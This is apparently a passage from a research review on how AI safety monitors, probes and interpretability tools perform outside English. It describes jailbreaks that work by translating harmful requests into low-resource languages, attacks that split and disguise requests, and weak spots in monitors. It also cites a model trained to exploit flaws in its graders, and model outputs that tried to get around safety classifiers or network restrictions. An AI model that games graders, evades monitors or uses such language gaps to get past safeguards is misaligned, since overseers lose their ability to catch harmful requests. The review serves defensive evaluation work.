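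Important signals can be missing from a dictionary's features even when its fidelity is high. Qian and Scherrer found that the middle layers of Gemma carry a signal that makes the model write in English. Adding this signal as a single direction to the activation at the end of a prompt switched most answers to English. They then tried to produce the same switch with dictionary features. When the signal came from translations into English, intervening on whole activations produced English in 76% to 97% of answers, while intervening on features left the share at its normal 0% to 5%.

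The 50 most relevant features captured 80% of the direction at layer 13, but only 48% at layer 15 and 54% at layer 16, where the signal took effect. Larger dictionaries and stronger interventions did not help. These results show that a model's behaviour can depend on something its dictionary mostly fails to capture, although another dictionary might still capture the signal. The signal also concerns the output language, so a safety concept might behave differently.

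A dictionary's training text also affects which features it contains. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, treats gaps in that text as a separate reason for missed concepts, one that a better algorithm alone would not fix. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for example, audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the models that grade its answers. A dictionary trained on general text had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting the graders. In an earlier experiment they cite, auditing agents succeeded with a dictionary trained on documents about those flaws and failed with one trained without them.

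That audit was in English, but for the same reason, a dictionary trained mostly on English text could lack a concept that appears mainly in Hausa text. Upadhyaya and Sikdar trained their Llama and Qwen dictionaries on chatbot conversations and a large, mostly English text collection. They checked the dictionaries' quality on samples of the same mixture and on English Wikipedia articles, but not separately in each of the eight languages. Some of the low overlap they found could therefore come from the dictionaries rather than the models.

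A dictionary can still contain features for some languages outside its training mixture. Andrylie and colleagues used a dictionary trained on text classified as 74% English, with German, French, Spanish and Italian making up the rest. They found features specific to Korean, Thai and Hindi, among other languages. Switching off a language's features made the model worse at predicting text in that language and had much less effect on others.

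Out of about two million features, 540 qualified as specific to one language and 503 as shared by several. Most of the language-specific ones were in the middle and late layers, while features shared by at least nine of the 15 languages were mostly in the early and middle layers. To qualify, a feature had to be active on more than 10% of the tokens in some language, so the remaining features are not necessarily independent of language. That threshold would also exclude almost any feature for a specific danger such as nerve agents. The experiment shows that dictionaries can capture the general character of Korean text, but it doesn't test whether they capture the rare concepts that a safety audit looks for.

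### Behaviour that occurs in only one language

If a model misbehaves only in Polish, English prompts may never activate the features involved. Even a perfect dictionary would not help, because which features activate depends on the prompt.

If a feature is never active on n random English prompts, the 95% upper limit on the share of such prompts that activate it is about 3/n, or 0.03% for 10,000 prompts. Testing more English prompts lowers this limit only for prompts like those tested, and gives no information about how often the feature is active in Polish.

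Such behaviour could easily arise by accident. Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or other languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five such conversations and found that the model represented the other language well before it wrote in it. They suspected faulty training data and later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

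In that case the problem showed up on English prompts, so an English audit could have found it. A similar mistake that affected only Hindi prompts could have gone unnoticed. Differences of degree between languages are already well documented. For example, the Qwen model answered most harmful requests in Tajik but few in English. An audit using only the English prompts would have recorded mostly refusals, giving auditors little reason to examine what the model does when it complies.

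An auditor can also search the dictionary's labels for suspicious concepts without running any prompts, although this works only if the dictionary's training text included the relevant material. A hidden trait may also leave traces on prompts that do not trigger it. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined the altered Claude Haiku 3.5, they found references to its hidden motive even on general questions. But that model had learned its motive from English documents and acted on it in English, so this is only weak evidence that a Polish-only behaviour would leave traces in English.

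### Tools that describe activations in words

Newer tools avoid some of these problems by describing an activation in ordinary sentences. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The first, V, turns an activation into a written description, and the second, R, tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training minimises the average error:

‖h − R(V(h))‖²

*Activation Oracles* (2025) introduced the activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. The auditor inserts the activations into the oracle's prompt and asks, for example, whether the text that produced them contains a harmful request.

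These tools can help auditors find things that dictionaries miss. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditing agents identified the hidden motive of the altered Claude Haiku 3.5 in 12% to 15% of attempts when they had these tools' descriptions, and in less than 3% without them, even when they had other interpretability tools.

There is much less evidence about how well the tools work outside English. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether the tool can pick up clues about a writer's native language, but all the essays are in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated some descriptions into French and found that the second model could still rebuild the activations fairly well, but this tests the language of the description rather than the prompt.

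They also ran their tool on a multilingual set of exam questions. One description mentioned "Hausa/Yoruba MMLU-style question conventions", so the tool clearly detected something about the language and the type of text. But Hausa and Yoruba are unrelated, and the paper does not give accuracy by language.

Even a good reconstruction score would not show that the dictionary captures what an auditor needs to know. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports on a similar tool whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. A description such as "an informal question in Yoruba" might distinguish an activation from nearly all the others without mentioning that the question is about making a weapon.

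*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a related objection to claims about what a model believes. If an activation is described as showing that the model thinks it is being tested, it may reflect only the format of a test question. By the same reasoning, a description of a Swahili prompt as "suspicious" might reflect the content of the request, or only that Swahili is rare in the training data.

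Errors may also be harder to notice with a natural language autoencoder than with a dictionary. When a dictionary fails on Telugu, the auditor may see few active features or a poor reconstruction. A natural language autoencoder writes several hundred words about any activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that it often invents details even for English text. An auditor who cannot read the original prompt would have trouble spotting the invented details.

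Another obstacle is the amount of text an audit must generate, since each description takes about 500 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in texts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Texts reach that limit in fewer words in languages that need more tokens per word. Balani and Panda measured 8.19 tokens per English word for Telugu on Qwen, and at that rate 10,000 tokens would cover the equivalent of about 1,200 English words.

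## Whether speakers of low-resource languages face gaps that nobody detects

Most experiments on how probes and dictionary features work in languages other than English used open models, whose internals anyone can examine. Much less is public about the monitors that companies run on their own products. Speakers of Igbo or Amharic face an undetected gap if such a monitor works worse in their language and nobody has measured the difference.

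### What developers publish about their monitors

Google runs a monitor on Gemini that looks for requests to help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues, whose research informed that monitor, compared several probe designs on nine test sets. The table gives the error rates of the probe they chose for further experiments. (A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards.)

| Test set | Type of error | Error rate |
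|---|---|---|
| Short coding prompts | False alarms | 0.7% |
| Short harmless security questions | False alarms | 6.7% |
| Long coding prompts | False alarms | 1.2% |
| Harmless conversations about security | False alarms | 11.5% |
| Short attacks | Missed attacks | 8.6% |
| Long attacks | Missed attacks | 3.0% |
| Attacks spread over several messages | Missed attacks | 26.3% |
| Attacks using known jailbreaks | Missed attacks | 2.4% |
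| Attacks rewritten as stories | Missed attacks | 42.5% |

None of the nine test sets isolates a language, and the appendix doesn't break down sample sizes by language either. The table shows why a breakdown can matter. With a single threshold, the probe missed 2% of one kind of attack and 42% of another, and the researchers could see this only because they had kept the test sets separate.

Google may have tested other languages without reporting it. Some of the test data comes from real user traffic, which may include languages other than English. But a rare language hardly affects the result of a pooled test. One test set contained 33,132 short coding prompts. If one in a thousand were in Swahili, false alarms on ten of those 33 prompts would raise the set's overall rate by only 0.03 percentage points.

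Anthropic's published results leave the same uncertainty. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the model's activations during every conversation. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate language model trained as a classifier also examines the conversation. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries. The paper does not break down either figure by language or mention translated training data. However, Cunningham and colleagues generated their data with a method from an earlier Anthropic paper, and that method may have included translation.

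Developers publish some results for languages other than English. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes three multilingual capability benchmarks and warns that output quality varies by language. The headings for its tests of harmful requests and analysis of the model's internals do not mention language, although the results under them could cover several languages. Capability is also easier to test because benchmarks already exist in many languages, while a monitor needs labelled harmful and harmless prompts in each one.

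A developer might also have good reason to keep results private. If it published a table showing that its monitor misses most harmful requests in Amharic, attackers would know which language to use. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a language was never tested or was tested with bad results.

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), strong protections in cybersecurity and biology allow the company to offer Fable to all users. If such a protection were weak in one language, anyone with a translation tool could exploit the weakness.

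### Harmful tool requests in seven languages

Behavioural studies show how much a monitor would have to catch. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* tested ten models on 296 harmful requests in English, Chinese, Hindi, Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. Each request came with the address of a web page that would help with the harmful task. The model decided whether to fetch the page and, if it did, then wrote an answer. The researchers changed only the language of the request and kept the page and system prompt in English.

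| Models | Fetched the page: English | Chinese and Hindi | Four lower-resource languages | Harmful answers after fetching: English | Chinese and Hindi | Four lower-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four open models, 3–14 billion parameters | 61.7% | 75.6% | 92.1% | 64.3% | 58.4% | 52.7% |
| Two open models, 27–31 billion parameters | 33.1% | 41.0% | 39.9% | 56.0% | 64.2% | 62.8% |
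| Four commercial models | 39.1% | 43.7% | 70.9% | 46.5% | 67.2% | 60.7% |
| All ten | 46.9% | 55.9% | 73.2% | 55.5% | 63.1% | 57.9% |

On average, the models fetched the page for 46.9% of harmful requests in English and 67.4% in the other six languages, and every model had a higher rate in those languages than in English. One of the largest increases was in Claude Haiku 4.5, which fetched the page for 21.3% of the requests in English and 77.4% in Igbo.

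Poor translation explains only a small part of this. Across the ten models, the gap between Igbo and English was 27.5 percentage points. It was still 23.3 points among the requests that automated judges considered faithful to the meaning and harmful intent of the original. No native speaker checked the translations, so some awkward phrasing may have gone unnoticed.

The four commercial models fetched the page for 39.1% of harmful requests in English and 73.3% in Igbo. When the researchers replaced these with harmless requests to summarise a page, the rate was about 95% in both languages. This suggests that the models became much less selective in Igbo, rather than simply using tools more often. When the request contained no web address, the commercial models still used the tool for more harmful requests in the other languages (between 23.9% and 57.9%) than in English (14.9%).

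Translating the system prompt and tool descriptions into Chinese, Hindi, Igbo or Swahili, an obvious remedy, made the problem worse. With everything else unchanged, it raised the commercial models' rate for harmful requests by 6 to 12 points.

The four commercial models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1. Their developers have since released much stronger models, so the gaps may have changed.

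Older research found a similar pattern in ordinary conversation. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 produced harmful content 1% of the time in English and 35% of the time in low-resource languages (38% in Igbo). These are not figures for current models. The paper's introduction attributes an example from the same study to GPT-5, which OpenAI had not released in 2024, but a later section attributes it to GPT-4.

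### How much other safeguards help

A weak monitor matters less if another safeguard stops the request, but the other safeguards may be weak in the same languages. Developers usually rely on more than one, and Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in December 2026 that its tools for translating activations into text, which some of its monitors use, were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

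Suppose that a harmful request succeeds only if the model answers it and the monitor misses it. Take Aziz and colleagues' average refusal rates for high-resource and low-resource languages, 87.9% and 43.9%, and the detection rates from the earlier bell-curve example, 75% in English and 37% in a second language. If the model and the monitor fail independently, the share of harmful requests that gets past both is

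English: (1 − 0.879) × (1 − 0.75) ≈ 3%

Second language: (1 − 0.439) × (1 − 0.37) ≈ 35%

In the second language, the model answers about 4.6 times as many harmful requests and the monitor misses about 2.5 times as large a share of them. These gaps multiply, so nearly 12 times as many harmful requests succeed. The numbers come from different settings and do not describe a real product.

The failures may not be independent, since a request that confuses the model could also confuse the monitor. If they overlap as much as possible, 12% of harmful requests succeed in English and 56% in the second language. If they overlap as little as possible, none succeed in English and 19% succeed in the second language. The model fails on 56% of requests there and the monitor on 63%, which adds up to 119%, so both must fail on at least 19%. At these rates, more harmful requests succeed in the second language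 than in English, however much the failures overlap in either language.

Some evidence suggests that different kinds of safeguard compensate for each other's weaknesses. Cunningham and colleagues compared detectors on about 7,000 conversations in which people had tried to get help with weapons. Scores from a probe and a classifier were less similar than scores from two classifiers, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. They did not report this comparison by language. The results could differ in Swahili if the probe and the classifier both interpret the text poorly.

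The order of the safeguards matters as well, because Anthropic's classifier examines only the conversations that the probe sends on. In the bell-curve example, where English scores average 0 for harmless prompts and 3 for harmful ones, a threshold of 1.60 would send on 5.5% of the harmless prompts, matching the rate in Anthropic's trial. If all scores fall by 1 in the second language, the shares of harmful prompts that reach the classifier are

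English: 1 − Φ(1.60 − 3) ≈ 92%

Second language: 1 − Φ(1.60 − 2) ≈ 66%

Even a perfect classifier would miss the other 34% in the second language, because it would never examine them. The resulting 66% detection rate is still much better than the strict monitor's 37%, so a lenient first stage offers real protection against a moderate shift in scores. But the probe also contributes 55% of the final score in Anthropic's system, so a low probe score could let a conversation through even if the classifier recognised the harm.

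### Models that barely understand a language

A small model's poor Igbo limits, to some extent, the harm it can do in that language. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* tested whether each model could state in English the aim of a harmful request. The models with 3 to 14 billion parameters succeeded on 99.2% of the English requests, but on only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in the four lower-resource languages.

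These models' answers also became less harmful in those languages, mainly on requests they had not understood. Excluding requests to reproduce copyrighted text, the rate of harmful answers fell from 63.8% in English to 53.7% on requests the models misunderstood, but rose slightly, from 67.9% to 71.0%, on requests they understood.

The larger and commercial models understood far more, with success rates of 60.1% to 94.7% in the lower-resource languages. They also did more harm outside English. The four commercial models both fetched a page and gave a harmful answer for 17.7% of harmful requests in English, compared with 28.2% to 55.3% in the other languages. Poor comprehension therefore gives the least protection with the most capable models, and will probably give less as models learn more languages.

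The figures for harmful answers are less certain than those for fetched pages because a language model graded the answers. Native speakers checked its grades in English, Chinese and Hindi, but not in the other four languages, where the grades from a different company's model matched 73% to 86% of the time.

Attackers can exploit a gap in a language they do not speak by translating a request with a free tool and then translating the answer back. Lucas and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which attacks on GPT-4 succeeded less than 1% of the time in English but more than 50% of the time in Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Combining several low-resource languages raised the success rate to nearly 80%. A gap in Zulu can therefore also harm people who speak only English.

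An attacker who hides a request may get worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that hide a request by splitting it up and disguising the output. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and 32.3% with the other. Using a low-resource language could also reduce accuracy, but the difference between the two attacks shows how much the reduction can vary.

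### What behavioural tests can miss

A developer could look for gaps by grading a model's answers in every language, without examining the monitor. This can work well, and the tool-request study found large differences without reading activations. But the answers alone can mislead. After fetching a page, Llama-3.2-3B gave harmful answers to 40.0% of requests in English and 10.8% in Swahili, which makes Swahili look much safer, even though the model had fetched the page for 98.0% of the harmful requests in Swahili, compared with 64.2% in English.

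As the study's Swahili results showed, answers that seem safe may be failures rather than refusals. When the researchers told the small models to answer in Igbo, only 8.9% of the answers that a judge marked as harmless were refusals, and 69.6% were unusable. A more capable model might answer the same requests.

A model's good behaviour can also hide a bad monitor. If the model refuses almost every harmful request in German, its answers don't show whether the monitor would have caught those requests. A gap in the monitor would matter once somebody found a way past the refusals, because the developer would then need the monitor to work.

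Testing the complete system with its safeguards switched on avoids this problem. Cunningham and colleagues report that people spent about 1,700 hours and made roughly 198,000 attempts to break Anthropic's system. The company offered up to $35,000 for a successful attack. Only one attack worked on more than five of the eight target questions about weapons, and none obtained detailed answers to all eight.

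The paper describes no rule against attacks in other languages, so some people probably tried translation. Attackers had a strong incentive to find out whether simply asking in a language such as Zulu would defeat the system. This is evidence against a large, easily exploited gap in that system, but it is much weaker evidence about smaller gaps or any particular language, because the paper does not list the languages people tried. The attacks also would not show how often the system blocks harmless requests.

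Independent researchers could fill some of these gaps, but few have tried. Lucas and colleagues reviewed 207 studies of AI safety and found that only 18 tested low-resource languages in a meaningful way. They searched only for publications in English and argue that the true share is probably lower. It could also be higher, since researchers who publish in other languages may be more likely to study low-resource languages.

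### False alarms on harmless requests

A bad monitor can miss harms, and it also gets in the way of people with ordinary questions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company made Fable 5's safeguards deliberately cautious, so they sometimes catch harmless requests, which a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answers. The safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate could be much higher for speakers of a rare language with almost no effect on that average.

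Speakers of low-resource languages can face worse than a weaker answer. In one example from Lucas and colleagues, GPT-4 refused to help a student who asked in Javanese about the mass killings in Indonesia in 1965–66, but gave a substantive answer to the same question in English. They argue that systems built around English may also mistake questions about Muslim religious practice for extremism. These examples don't measure how often such failures occur, whereas Qwen was measured refusing 39.8% of harmless requests in Yoruba.

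The commercial models in the tool-request study did not show this problem. They fetched pages for harmless requests about as often in Igbo as in English. But those requests only asked for a summary, which makes them easy to recognise as harmless. Harmless questions about medicines, pesticides or a violent period of local history would be a harder test.

Balani and Panda's AUROCs on Qwen, 0.993 in French and 0.786 in Swahili, suggest that harmful prompts are much harder to separate from hard negatives in Swahili. If the scores follow bell curves of equal spread and the operator sets a threshold for each language to catch 75% of harmful prompts, the monitor would flag about 0.3% of these harmless prompts in French and 33% in Swahili. Raising the Swahili threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the monitor would miss more harmful requests.

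A second check can remove some false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than their classifiers did, and in their full system a classifier reviews the requests the probe flags. This review helps speakers of a low-resource language only if the classifier works in that language.

People who have to rephrase a blocked question may also pay more for the extra attempts. Many services charge by the token, and Lucas and colleagues cite research showing that users of non-Latin scripts can pay up to 5.6 times as much for an equivalent exchange.

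### Deception and false answers

Most multilingual research on safety probes concerns harmful requests, but there is some evidence on false answers. Datta and colleagues' English-trained error detectors performed close to chance in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Detectors trained in each language reached an AUROC of about 0.70, which is still too low for a useful alarm. If the scores for correct and wrong answers were normally distributed with equal variance, such a detector would catch about 6% of wrong answers at a 1% false alarm rate.

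Kramár and colleagues cite work in which probes detected deceptive intent in a model. None of the multilingual experiments in earlier sections tested for deception. A test in Swahili would need examples in which the model clearly knew the truth and chose to mislead. Such examples are hard to identify when a false statement might only mean that the model misunderstood the question.

Gaps in monitoring are also harder to measure when misbehaviour is rare. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Claude Opus 5, fewer than 0.01% of outputs showed the model trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions or, more rarely, to access a service without permission. At that rate, 100,000 outputs in one language would contain fewer than ten examples, too few to estimate reliably how many others a monitor had missed.

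## Validating monitors and reporting their accuracy language by language

A developer can find gaps like these through language-stratified validation, which means testing its monitor separately in each language and reporting each result. This requires labelled prompts and people who speak the languages, but no new interpretability method.

### How an average hides a failing language

Suppose that 95% of the harmful requests a monitor receives are in languages where it detects 90% of them, and the other 5% are in languages where it detects 40%. The overall detection rate is

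0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 40% = 87.5%

That looks like a monitor performing slightly below 90% everywhere. If it failed completely in the second group, the overall rate would still be 85.5%. A larger test would measure the overall rate more precisely, but that rate would still hide the difference between the groups.

Gao reports a real case from tests on AI agents. One monitor, which read the visible text, had an overall false alarm rate of 2.67%, or 2 out of 75 harmless cases. Both false alarms came from tasks in the messaging app Slack, where the rate was 14.29%. These groups were kinds of task, but the arithmetic is the same for languages. An operator who wants to protect every group has to limit the worst rate instead of the average:

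max over L of FPR_L ≤ α

Here FPR_L is the false alarm rate in language L and α is the highest rate the operator will accept. Gao did not enforce such a limit, because several groups had too few cases to measure the rate.

The same problem arises when a developer reports only its English results. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark of harmful requests in West African languages, warns that a model documented as 90% safe in English may comply with 45% to 65% of such requests in those languages.

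### The steps of a validation

A full validation could go as follows:

1. List the languages to test, by how many people use the model in them and by how much harm a failure could do.
2. Ask native speakers to write the prompts or correct translations, and match each harmful request with a harmless one in similar wording.
3. Set each language's threshold on one part of the prompts and keep the rest for testing.
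4. Fix the model version, probe, layer and thresholds before running the test.
5. Report the detection rate and false alarm rate in each language, with the number of prompts and a 95% interval for each rate.
6. Name the languages that nobody has tested, and repeat the validation when the model changes.

Balani and Panda recommend testing monitors in every language on harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones, which developers could translate or write from scratch. The local thresholds, fixed before testing, come from Aziz and colleagues. Gao also fixed the rest of the monitor in advance and used the test data only once. Earlier, in 2019, Mitchell and colleagues proposed reporting results separately for different groups in model cards, the short documents that describe a model's uses and limits.

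The fourth step includes the model version because compression can change activations. Balani and Panda ran their models in a compressed 4-bit form that fits on a single small graphics chip. That is reasonable for research, but a threshold set on a compressed model may be wrong for the version people use.

### Which languages to test

Ranking languages by number of users would leave out some that attackers are likely to try, since anyone with a translation tool can pick the language in which a monitor is weakest. The list should therefore include a few languages with hardly any users. *LSR* cites Igala, a Nigerian language with almost no text in established datasets and no safety data at all. *LSR* also notes that companies are building frontier models into health, legal and government services in Nigeria, Ghana and Senegal, where a missed warning or a wrongly blocked question could do more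 damage than in casual use.

The languages a developer says it trained on are not a reliable guide to which languages its model understands. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested six models on 400 harmful prompts in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Aya 101, which was explicitly trained on African languages, had one of the lowest comprehension rates in Yoruba, at 0.28. Refusal rates were up to 69% in English but as low as 0% in Yoruba, largely because the models did not understand the Yoruba prompts. The study recommends safety evaluations specific to each language. When such an evaluation tests a monitor, it should also check whether the model understands each request, for example by asking it to state the request's aim in English, because a request the monitor misses matters less if the model could not have acted on it.

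### Writing and checking the prompts

In an example of careful preparation, Oppong and colleagues had native speakers correct and adapt the translations, review each other's work, and discuss disagreements until they agreed. These annotators were all co-authors of the paper, an arrangement that would be hard to repeat in 50 languages.

When native speakers are scarce, researchers have to extrapolate. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark in ten African languages, had native speakers check 20 translations in each of Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo. The researchers used these judgments to set a cut-off of 70% on an automatic quality score, then applied it to the six languages without native-speaker checks. They acknowledge that the same cut-off may not suit every language family. The samples were also small. Even if all 20 translations in a language had been good, up to 14% of that language's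 translations could have been bad. The test sets range from 435 entries in Swahili to 39 in Nyanja.

Matched harmless prompts are hard to write even in English. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) found that a classifier using only word counts could separate the labels in 14 public safety datasets with an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00. For their own data, they had Claude write each harmful request together with a harmless twin, typically changing about seven words. A program tracked words that appeared mostly on one side so that later pairs could use them on the other. Even then, among about 520,000 pairs, those with "never" only in the harmful request outnumbered those with it only in the harmless one by 13,896. An editing pass cut this imbalance roughly in half.

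A model that writes poor Twi cannot produce such pairs in Twi, so people would have to write most of them. They could still check the pairs easily by training a classifier on word counts or prompt length alone. If the classifier does well, the prompts are too easy. Balani and Panda ran the length check on their hard English prompts and got an AUROC of 0.534, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

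The test requests should also be new to the probe. Balani and Panda trained their probe on all of their English prompts and then tested it on translations of those same prompts, so its accuracy on new requests could be lower. Overlap does not always matter. Gao found that 207 of the 969 test requests in one published dataset also appeared in its training set, but removing them barely changed the results.

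### How many harmful prompts each language needs

If a monitor's true miss rate is p, the chance that it catches all n harmful prompts in a test is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1%, n is 299 after rounding up. An auditor who sees no misses in 299 prompts can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1% for prompts like those.

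With many languages, some will pass by luck. If the true miss rate were exactly 1% in all 50 languages, the chance that at least one would get through 299 prompts without a miss is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. To be 95% confident about all the languages at once, the auditor can divide the 5% risk of error between them:

n = ln(0.05 / 50) / ln(0.99) ≈ 688

That makes 34,400 harmful prompts in total. The test is also very strict, since a monitor that misses one harmful prompt in 1,000 would pass it in a given language only about half the time and would almost certainly fail it in at least one of the 50 languages.

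Most monitors miss more than 1%, so an interval around the measured detection rate is usually more informative than a pass-or-fail result. The table gives approximate 95% intervals for a monitor that detects 90% of the test prompts and one that detects 40%.

| Harmful prompts tested | Interval at 90% detection | Interval at 40% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 74–97% | 25–58% |
| 100 | 83–94% | 31–50% |
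| 300 | 86–93% | 35–46% |
| 1,000 | 88–92% | 37–43% |

Thirty good prompts are enough to tell a monitor that mostly works from one that mostly fails. The effort needed to certify a 1% miss rate therefore does not justify a developer's doing no testing in Amharic.

### How many harmless prompts the threshold needs

Setting a threshold requires a separate set of harmless prompts. Gao's method ranks these prompts by score and sets the threshold at the lowest of their scores that still gives 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is within the limit. By the same formula as before, this requires at least 59 prompts for a limit of 5% and 299 for a limit of 1%.

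Gao sets no threshold when there are too few harmless prompts to support the chosen limit on false alarms. One test had only 23 independent harmless tasks, too few even for a 10% limit. The monitor raised no alarms because it had no threshold, so Gao did not count this as a false alarm rate of zero. A developer with too few harmless prompts in Khmer should do the same and report that the monitor has no validated threshold in that language. Aziz and colleagues improved their detectors with 32 or fewer harmless examples, but by Gao's method 32 examples cannot support a false alarm limit below about 9%.

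Using only the minimum number of harmless prompts also makes the monitor less sensitive. In the earlier bell-curve example, where harmful prompts score three standard deviations above harmless ones, the ideal threshold for a 1% false alarm rate catches 75% of harmful prompts. With only 299 harmless prompts, the threshold has to be set at their highest score, which typically reduces detection to about 57%. With 3,000, detection is about 70%. A monitor whose signal is equally strong in Khmer and English could therefore catch a smaller share of harmful prompts in Khmer because the developer had fewer harmless Khmer prompts.

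Harmless prompts are easier to collect than harmful ones because most ordinary traffic is harmless. Someone still has to screen that traffic, and it will contain few hard negatives, so the false alarm rate on hard negatives needs a separate test. That estimate can also be quite uncertain, since three false alarms in 300 prompts give a 95% interval of 0.3% to 2.9%.

All of these numbers assume that the prompts are independent, so ten paraphrases of one request should count as roughly one. False alarms also become more likely the more chances a monitor has to raise one. Gao calculates that if a harmless task gives a monitor ten independent chances to raise a false alarm, each with a probability of 5%, then 40% of harmless tasks will trigger at least one. Some probes score every token, and Telugu text can have several times as many tokens as its English equivalent. Even if the false alarm rate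 per token were the same in both languages, Telugu speakers could have far more of their conversations flagged. Developers should therefore report the rate per conversation.

### How many labels it takes to train a probe

If an English probe fails in Swahili and a new threshold does not fix it, the developer may have to train a probe on Swahili prompts. Wu and Wei offer the best available guide to how many that might take. They trained probes on 20 models from five families, with between 32 and a million labelled examples, on six tasks. They measured the error of each probe as 1 − AUROC and found two regularities. With plenty of labels, the error approaches a floor that falls as the model gets larger:

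E(N) = A · N^(−α)

N is the number of parameters in billions, and A and α are constants fitted to the data. With D labels, the error is

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

With no labels, the error is 0.5, the same as guessing. It falls halfway from there to the floor when D = B/√N, where B is another fitted constant, so larger models need fewer labels to reach that point. For recognising false statements, the halfway point was about 8,200 labels for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and 240 for one with 72 billion.

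The number of labels the probes needed varied widely between tasks. The table shows the results for two sizes of Qwen2.5. A dash means that a million labels were not enough.

| Task | 7B, AUROC 0.90 | 7B, AUROC 0.95 | 72B, AUROC 0.90 | 72B, AUROC 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 920 | 19,000 | 120 | 790 |
| Agreement with false claims | 3,000 | – | 780 | 2,200 |
| False statements | – | – | 2,900 | – |
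| Policy violations | 220,000 | – | 88,000 | – |
| Harmful requests in injected text | 8,200 | – | 1,300 | 83,000 |
| Harmful requests in jailbreaks | – | – | 20,000 | – |

These figures are for a probe that reads every layer and token. A simpler probe on the last token did better when there were few labels, by up to 0.28 AUROC on the largest model with 32 labels. On the false-statement task, the more complex probe generally needed about 10,000 or more labels to outperform the simpler one. If that also holds outside English, a developer with a few hundred Swahili prompts should start with the simple probe.

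However, Wu and Wei's data appears to be entirely in English. They wrote the factual statements from English templates and kept only the English requests when a source of harmful requests was multilingual. Some of the public datasets they examined for comparison are multilingual, but they did not use these to fit the laws and report no results by language.

The table is therefore an unreliable guide to how many labels a Swahili probe needs. Even in English, the constants differed between tasks and model families, and Wu and Wei fitted them separately each time. A new language probably needs its own constants too. A developer could estimate them by training Swahili probes on several small models from one family, then use them to predict the AUROC for the next size up. In English, such predictions were within 0.02 of the measured AUROC in 72% of cases. The equations fit the miss rate at a 1%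 false alarm rate about as well, and that miss rate is closer to what an operator needs to know.

### What laws and official tests ask for

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, carry out and document adversarial tests, and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. Under the code, monitoring inputs and outputs is one possible safeguard, and evaluations should have external validity, meaning their results should hold outside the test. Neither document sets a detection rate that a monitor must reach, in English or any other language. A regulator could argue that an English test lacks external validity for a model used in Greek, but that would be an interpretation.

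The Act is more specific about high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers have to declare how accurate these systems are and, where appropriate, how well they perform for specific groups of people, which might include speakers of a particular language. But this duty covers the system's performance at its task, and a monitor inside the model could fail in Maltese without affecting that performance.

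Official testers have gone further than the law requires. In a 2025 joint exercise led by Singapore's AI safety institute, government bodies from several countries tested two open models in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about five kinds of harm, and both people and a language model judged the answers. The models' safety and the automated judge's reliability both varied between languages. If the prompts were spread evenly, there were about 600 per language, or 120 for each kind of harm. That is enough to find large gaps, but not to certify a 1% miss rate for each kind of harm in each language. The exercise tested only the models' answers, but an institute with access to a model's activations could reuse the prompts to test a monitor.

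None of the studies cited here proposes a minimum accuracy that an internal monitor should reach in each language. Gao comes closest, having set a requirement of 80% detection at false alarm limits of 5% and 10% before looking at the results it applied to. None of the monitors in Gao's four tests met it. Gao did not apply the requirement to each language separately or present 80% as a universal standard. For example, an 80% minimum at a 1% false alarm rate would be met in French but not in Hindi on Balani and Panda's hard prompts, where the earlier estimates put detection at about 87% and 41%.

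### Cost and the number of languages

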